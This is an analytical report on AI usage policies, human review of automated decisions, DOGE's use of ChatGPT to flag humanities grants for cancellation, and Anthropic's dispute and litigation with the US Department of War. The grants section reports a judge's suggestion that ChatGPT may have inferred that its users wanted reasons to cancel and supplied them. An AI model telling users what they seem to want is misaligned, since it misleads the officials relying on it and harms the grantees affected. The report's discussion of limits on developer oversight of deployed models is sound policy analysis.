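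Both companies also restrict social scoring, the rating of people on their behaviour or character. OpenAI prohibits it outright, and its wording covers any evaluation of individuals based on "personal traits". Taken literally, that would rule out many hiring tools that the high-stakes clause allows with human review. Anthropic prohibits scoring people for trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". A letting agency could apparently comply by notifying tenants that it scores them, even if they object.

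Neither company's policy requires customers to keep records of their reviews or submit to an audit. OpenAI requires advance approval for police, intelligence and national security users and for businesses that resell direct access to its models, but not for insurers, banks, employers or benefits offices. The customer alone therefore judges whether its review was good enough. There are practical reasons for this, since no developer could inspect every business that uses its models, and a hospital would not want a developer reading its patients' files.

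Anthropic's disclosure rule could in theory lead affected people to report violations, since someone who knows that AI helped refuse their claim can complain. However, the customer does not have to name Anthropic or Claude, so that person would not know which AI company to complain to.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In spring 2025, two US government employees used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

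The two men, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created that year to cut spending. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated each grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Fox looked for more grants to end among those that staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

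The resulting sheet had about 1,160 rows. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old Boston Pops concert recordings, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them. The words "at all" in the question could explain much of the result even if ChatGPT made no such inference, since almost any work of history relates in some way to some group of people.

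Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to produce the final lists. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. McMahon counted 1,057 that DOGE had cancelled solely because it had identified them as DEI-related.

This case is a useful test of the human-review rule because people were involved throughout. Fox and Cavanaugh read the spreadsheet descriptions but none of the applications, and neither had experience managing grants. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT's DEI rationale and spared the grant. McMahon found no evidence of "any meaningful review".

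Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, was much closer to the reviewer that Anthropic's policy describes. He ran the agency, and the law gave him the final say over its grants. But nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the rationales. In an email on 1 April, he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, while conceding that "it's your decision". In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he noted that DOGE also wanted to cancel grants to reduce the deficit. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices and sent them from an address outside the agency. They typed McDonald's name at the bottom of each notice, so an auditor who checked only for a qualified official's signature would have found one.

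OpenAI's current wording was written after these events, and even it might not prohibit them. A humanities grant may not be an "essential government service", and Fox could say he was the human reviewer. Anthropic's current rule would fit better, because it covers ending government "assistance" and requires a qualified reviewer. But most of the notices went to organisations, and Anthropic exempts business operations that do not decide about a specific individual. DOGE could also have called the answers internal analysis.

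OpenAI was not a party to the lawsuit, and there is no public sign that it warned or banned anyone over the episode. It would have had little evidence to act on at the time. It could have seen over a thousand short questions about whether humanities projects related to DEI, but a university might ask the same questions when reviewing its own funding. As McMahon describes them, none of the prompts mentioned cancelling anything.

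The facts became known because the grant holders sued. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI, and produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered a fuller search. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the plaintiffs also accused McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh of using the messaging app Signal for official business without preserving the messages. People who lose a benefit rarely have scholarly associations to sue on their behalf.

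The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce discretionary spending. A statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited the president's "clear mandate to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse". The government's best legal argument was that it does not have to subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that principle but held that Congress, not DOGE, sets the purposes of NEH funding. In May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but she replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". The case is now before a federal appeals court, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American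 Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) interprets the ruling as a finding that humans were not involved enough at each stage. This describes the facts fairly, but McMahon's legal conclusions do not depend on the lack of human involvement. The government would also have lost if two experts had spent a month on the applications and then cancelled the same grants for the same reason. The lack of review mattered because it left the government unable to separate its own reasons from those ChatGPT generated.

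### Do human reviewers catch bad recommendations?

Human review can be poor even when no AI is involved. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles that the creditor wins because the debtor never responds. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking about 55 pages of filings against more than a dozen legal requirements. Research assistants audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor, taking about 14 minutes on each. In 4% of these cases, a major defect should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have awarded less.

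Worledge and colleagues then had 66 law students review cases with or without an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to highlighted passages in the filings. Students who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. This is good evidence that a person with AI can be faster and more accurate than a person alone when the AI links its recommendations to the relevant passages. The students had more time than court staff do, so the study doesn't show what would happen at four minutes a case.

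Reviewers do worse when disagreeing takes work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra effort. In most offices, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, because an employee can accept a recommendation with a click but has to write a justification for overturning it.

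Evidence from hiring is mixed on whether people correct a biased AI. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters corrected some of the gender bias in an AI's shortlists but did slightly better without them. On a fairness ratio where higher is better, the AI's shortlists scored at most 0.699, the lists scored 0.791 after recruiters had picked from them, and candidates whom recruiters found by searching manually scored 0.813.

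Judges are less deferential than the 90% figure suggests. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and that several other studies found frequent overrides. But an override helps only if the person is right and the tool is wrong. In a laboratory study covered by the review, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone, so departing from the advice made their predictions less accurate on balance. Some judges do outperform the algorithm, so a court would need to identify them.

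Human review is therefore a meaningful limit only under certain conditions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, says reviewers need time, authority and the information needed to correct the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that they should train on cases known to be wrong and that their careers should not suffer if they slow the work down. Anthropic's policy covers reviewers' authority and competence but does not set a minimum review time or specify what they must see. OpenAI's high-stakes clause sets none of these conditions.

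An organisation could measure most of this by recording the minutes spent on each case and the share of recommendations that reviewers overturn, and by planting known errors to see how many reviewers catch. Without such figures, outsiders have to rely on assurances. For example, a public register of algorithms states that caseworkers have the final say over Avola, a tool used in benefits decisions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel pressure to accept a result that looks objective.

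### The law that binds the customer

Laws on automated decisions apply to the organisation that makes the decision, regardless of which model it uses or what its contract permits. The EU has the strictest of these laws.

The EU AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and governments since 2 February 2025. The ban covers rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. For example, it would cover a city that moves a family down the housing list because of unpaid library fines. Notifying people does not make such a score lawful, though it can make one permissible under Anthropic's policy. As written, OpenAI's ban is wider still, because it applies whether or not the score causes harm.

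The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific legislation, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Because the rule covers only solely automated decisions, an organisation might try to escape it by adding an employee who approves everything. European regulators' guidance therefore requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further by holding that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning,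 a yes-or-no label that officials almost always follow might count too.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems cover most of the areas in the companies' lists, including hiring, credit, benefits, and life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, avoid over-relying on them and reverse their output. Organisations that use them must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and in many cases must tell the people affected. These duties resemble Anthropic's rule, but a regulator can demand evidence and impose fines. Under the Act as passed, they start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, which is close to the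 gap in Anthropic's policy, but the exemption does not apply to systems that profile individuals. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

The United States has no general equivalent. For federal agencies, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal. DOGE's use of ChatGPT might well have qualified, but on the day the memorandum was issued, Fox reported that 1,208 termination notices had gone out. An agency's AI chief can waive the requirements, and the memorandum gives members of the public no right to sue. It also excludes national security systems, where some of the same protection depends on a clause in OpenAI's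 military agreement.

Private companies in the US face narrower rules. A lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if software made the decision. New York City bars employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion without a published, independent bias audit, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires of its customers. The audit measures the tool's results across groups and does not require anyone to review an individual rejection. For many American employers and landlords, the AI company's policy on human review is therefore stricter than the law, although a rejected applicant cannot enforce it.

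The grant holders won because the government had punished them for a viewpoint, so they did not need to rely on any rule about automated decisions. A disabled person whose payments stop because a model misread a medical form has no such claim. That person would have to use the benefit programme's appeal process or argue that the agency denied them a fair hearing.

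## Anthropic's Pentagon terms, a limit that existed only on paper

Anthropic can review flagged conversations and ban users on ordinary accounts, but it could do neither on the US military's classified networks. Its rules against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans applied there only because the companies that supplied Claude to the military had agreed to them.

### How Claude reached the military

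Anthropic got onto classified networks through other companies. A 2013 partnership with US intelligence agencies had opened Amazon's cloud to classified material, and Amazon invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026). In 2024 Palantir, a data-analysis company and long-standing defence contractor, partnered with Amazon and Anthropic to offer Claude to military and spy agencies on Palantir's systems.

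From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security agencies, through partner platforms of this kind. Commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle it better, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its lawsuits against the Department. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the Department's work.

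The partners agreed to a usage policy with an addendum for government work, and these terms always barred the two red-line uses. To Anthropic's knowledge, the Department did not object to either ban when it began using Claude Gov. While the bans were in force, the Department's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Because the partners had signed the policy, Anthropic's first complaint about a breach would probably have been against a company such as Palantir. Palantir would have had little reason to accuse its own customer.

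### What Anthropic could see and change

In its order of 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic could not view the Department's prompts or their risk scores, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Department or its main contractor had deployed it.

Anthropic also could not have quietly added a restriction later through a routine update. A deployed Claude model is static, so changing its behaviour means training a new model to replace it. The cloud providers and the Department test each new model with prompts that imitate real work before they approve it for use. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and the Department decides when a new model replaces the old one.

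Anthropic had a strong motive to stress how little it could do. The Department had accused it of seeking an "operational veto" over military operations, and a company that cannot reach its own model has no such veto in practice. But the Department offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach the model, and it later backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door. The lack of access that cleared Anthropic of that charge also left it unable to enforce its own red lines.

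Anthropic's one remaining technical control was how it trained the model before handing it over. In principle, it could train Claude Gov to refuse requests to select and fire on targets. This control would be crude, because a model given a list of names or coordinates often lacks information about who will act on its answer or with what authority. The Department could also discover the refusals in testing and reject the model.

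Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, saw this lever as a danger. He said on a podcast, quoted by Semafor, that Anthropic's model might have a "policy bias" from the company's culture and written principles. He was happy for Boeing to use Claude to build commercial jets but did not want it used on fighters. This is the Department's best technical argument, because tests based on sample prompts can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But it applies to any supplier that trains its own model, and the Department conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

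### The demand for any lawful use

The Department first demanded permission for all lawful uses in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models.

Hegseth made this demand general policy on 9 January 2026, in the AI strategy memorandum published by the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Department contract to buy AI services. Michael was therefore negotiating under an order that left little room for Anthropic's two exceptions.

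Under such a clause, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the Department applies to force in general, not a higher standard for machines (Defense One, 2026). The memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. A safeguard that exists only in the Department's own rules is therefore less secure than one that Congress has written into law.

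The rest of the memorandum helps explain the urgency. Hegseth wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven lead projects was to develop AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). He told the Department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons concerned imperfect alignment and reliability, so Hegseth had in effect already decided against it.

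The Department also had an argument about accountability. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer to Congress, the courts and voters for how the country fights. A contract that adds limits beyond the law gives part of that decision to a software supplier, which answers to its owners. Sean Parnell, the Department's chief spokesman, said the Department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes".

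Parnell's assurance that the Department wanted neither use raises the question of why it objected to banning both. A Pentagon official gave the Department's answer in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026): "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." An officer who has to decide quickly whether a defensive system counts as an autonomous weapon might hesitate or need a lawyer. The official's point is strongest where the terms are vague, and the two sides had not agreed on what "autonomous" or "surveillance" meant. It is weaker for a programme that takes months to plan, such as one that compiles profiles of millions of Americans, because the Department would have plenty of time to consult the contract.

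The Department could also have bought from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But according to Albergotti, Claude was one of the few models available for classified use at the time. This made Anthropic's terms matter more than an ordinary supplier's would, and gave the Department a fair reason to worry about depending on them.

### Why Anthropic kept two exceptions

Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each ban, and its case on weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine "vital" and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians.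 Anthropic offered to work with the Department on research to improve the models' reliability, but the Department did not accept.

This objection could stop applying as the models improve, and it leaves open who should judge when they are good enough. The Department tests the models on its own tasks and knows far more about combat, while Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't settle whether the models are good enough, because a weapon can be legal to deploy and still work badly.

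Anthropic based its surveillance ban on a gap in the law that lets US agencies buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that one such purchase may reveal little, but that AI can automatically combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and do so for a whole population. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

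On this view, a promise to obey the law offers little protection, since the law already permits much of what Anthropic feared. The Department would reply that Congress, not a company, should close the gap. Anthropic could agree and still decline to supply the tool until Congress acts. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that criticises both sides because a defence secretary and a chief executive were haggling over rules that Congress should be setting.

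### From December to the refusal

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025. The talks deteriorated in January, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

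That last point was difficult for Anthropic because it was willing to let Claude support missile defence. A system that detects and shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for a person is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, so Anthropic needed an exception to its own ban. The exception needed clear limits, such as whether it covered shooting down a crewed aircraft or destroying the launcher before it fires again. Contract drafters could settle such questions, but Michael had a point that the word "defensive" would not settle them by itself.

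On 15 February, Amodei emailed Michael that some of Anthropic's intent might have got "lost in the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Nine days later, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses or face penalties.

The Department sent new wording before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (*Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026) that the new wording paired apparent compromises with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei told Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Both descriptions come from Anthropic, but a clause could have that effect. For example, a ban on mass surveillance "except where authorised by law" would still allow any mass surveillance that was already legal.

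Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the request and that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. He offered to keep Claude available on Anthropic's proposed terms for as long as the Department needed to change suppliers.

### The disputed telephone call

The Department's most damaging story about Anthropic concerned a hypothetical missile attack. According to Albergotti's sources close to the administration, Michael asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic, given its ban on autonomous weapons, would let its models help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Amodei supposedly replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A defence official gave a similar account to The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia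 Inquirer, but described an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. The official paraphrased Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out."

Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. In a court declaration in March, Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

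The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Anthropic was discussing exceptions to its bans, and if a contract allows exceptions only with the supplier's consent, the customer has to ask for it. Michael could reasonably have understood this to mean that the Pentagon would need Anthropic's approval in an emergency, even if Anthropic meant that the parties would agree on exceptions in advance. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic was fighting the designation in court and The Next Web reports that Michael held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI.

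A clause permitting missile defence in advance would have removed the problem in that case, and Anthropic says it offered one. Cases that nobody foresees when drafting the contract are harder. In those, the Department would have had to stay within the ban, ask for consent or break the agreement.

Claude would have worked even if a commander had not called Anthropic first. Using a deployed model without asking might have put the Department or its contractor in breach of contract, but Anthropic could not have shut the model off and would not have seen the prompt. The Department was therefore objecting to a legal and political risk. That risk is real, because officers are supposed to keep to their contracts and a public accusation during a war could be damaging.

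### What the bans left open in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation. *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* (Straight Arrow News) notes that the Wall Street Journal also reported this, but that it was unclear exactly how the military had used Claude.

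Several news reports contrasted the raid with Anthropic's public policy, which bans using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance, but that policy did not apply because the military had its own. Nothing in the reports suggests a breach of the two bans Anthropic insisted on. Maduro is not an American, and helping people plan or carry out a raid is not autonomous warfare, even if the raid kills someone.

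The Iran war tested the weapons ban more severely. The United States and Israel began their strikes on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Trump had given the Department six months to phase the products out, so it could still use Claude during that period. Some coverage, including *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026), presented the military's use of Claude as happening despite the order.

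US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

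This use comes close to autonomous targeting, but the ban probably did not cover it. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, a human is still in the loop. The definition does not require the officer to spend a minimum amount of time examining the evidence or to reject a minimum share of the suggestions.

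The pace of the campaign shows why that matters. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That was ten times what had been possible before the system existed. The figure does not measure review time, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have studied some of the targets long before the war. But people who check a machine's recommendations under pressure often approve bad ones, and a ban that only requires a person to approve each strike would not cover such cases.

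Over the first 38 days of the war, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The White House said all were legitimate military targets. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. Questions about Claude grew after a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. In March, Defense One (2026) cautioned against accounts that gave Claude too large a role, since it was one part of the much larger Maven system.

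An error in such a system could start with an out-of-date map, a misread image, a summary by Claude or an officer's judgment. Finding the source would require the prompts, the outputs and a record of who approved what. The Department and its contractors might have those records. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it could not determine for itself whether Claude had contributed to a particular strike or whether a person had meaningfully reviewed it.

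The bans also left the military free to use Claude to help hack foreign computers, analyse intelligence about foreigners and support partially autonomous weapons. It is unclear how many Americans an agency could have monitored before the surveillance counted as "mass".

### How Anthropic asked about the raid

No monitoring system alerted Anthropic to the Venezuela operation. After the raid, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. According to Albergotti, a senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. A senior administration official then told Axios that the question had caused "real concerns across the Department of War". Anthropic denied expressing any concern and said it had discussed specific operations with its partners only in routine technical conversations.

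The court order almost certainly describes the same exchange, though it names neither the operation nor the vendor. The record did not show whether the Anthropic executive was asking about Claude's performance, the law or ethics. Anthropic took no steps to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it.

Anthropic was confident that the military had complied with its policy, according to an Axios report cited by The Washington Times (2026). It may well have been right, because the policy permitted so much. But it could not directly see how the military used Claude, so it had to rely on what its partners and the Department chose to tell it. If an agency had used Claude to search purchased location data on millions of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only through a leak or an admission.

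The episode also made it riskier for a supplier to ask how its product is being used. In his memorandum justifying the supply chain risk designation, Michael acknowledged that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use Anthropic had asked about, but he still listed the question among the reasons Anthropic had become a greater risk.

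## The penalty for refusing any lawful use, and the court rulings

At the meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department or any other federal agency. He said the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. That Korean War law lets the president require companies to fill defence orders. This account of the meeting came from Anthropic's head of policy, and the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed.

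The two threats are hard to reconcile, because excluding Anthropic makes sense if the military is safer without Claude, but not if the military needs Claude enough to compel the company to supply it. Compulsion would also have left the Department running software from an unwilling supplier, which is close to the danger that a supply chain designation is meant to prevent. Hegseth could have answered that an untrustworthy supplier is most dangerous when the military depends on its product, and he did praise Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting. But he was willing to drop both threats if Anthropic signed, even though signing would not have changed how Anthropic trains its models.

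### The orders of 27 February and the March designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The order gave the Department of War and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

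A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order.

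Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Treasury ended all use of Claude, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it, and the State Department told staff to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, relying on two statutes. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. According to its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. Michael also emailed Amodei new contract language on 4 March, commenting, "I think we are very close here." That week the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Department.

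### The two statutes

Both statutes let the government exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Both require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The statutes differ in whose conduct they cover, what that conduct must be and which court reviews the decision.

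| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War | The head of a federal agency |
| Whose conduct it covers | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
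| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute; the Secretary must explain himself to Congress | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Reviewing court in this dispute | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. In early rulings, the California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March, while the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* attributes the difference partly to the two statutes.

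### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, reviewed Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under section 3252. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. On motive, Lin relied largely on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company in a post of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's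 risk level had risen.

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found no support for this in the record. The Department had accepted the restrictions for two years, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also stated in a court filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties just by signing.

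Her reasoning is strongest on the government-wide ban, because a dispute over military contract terms gives the Treasury no reason to stop using Claude. The Department's own decision to exclude Anthropic is harder to classify. Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the Department's position in the same public statement, so the timing alone cannot show which provoked Hegseth. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) identified this problem in March. Punishing a company for refusing to take part in something it objects to is not automatically punishing speech, but in their insults the officials came close to admitting that Anthropic's speech was part of what angered them.

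Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by imposing the penalties before giving it notice or a chance to respond. With notice, Anthropic could quickly have corrected Michael's belief that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court required notice and a chance to reply before such a label, unless the government could show a particular need for urgency.

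Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as hacking and hidden code, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an "adversary". She also found that the Department had broken its own rules. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Department regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic.

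Lin concluded that the government's stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael produced the justification one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, and the government later dropped its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off in mid-operation. Officials also kept working with Anthropic. By April the White House was discussing projects that would use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports indicated the National Security Agency was deploying it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain the contrast between this work and its stated reasons, though it could have argued that a model may be acceptable for finding software flaws and still too risky for combat.

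Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could end its contracts with Anthropic by ordinary means and buy from a company that accepted any lawful use.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of something the military depends on. Thayer, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit case, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Such uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin's ruling allows, but a much weaker one for a ban at civilian agencies or a boycott by unrelated companies.

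### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a panel upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him.

The case depended on whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intent. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Katsas disagreed and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reading. It is a critical analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

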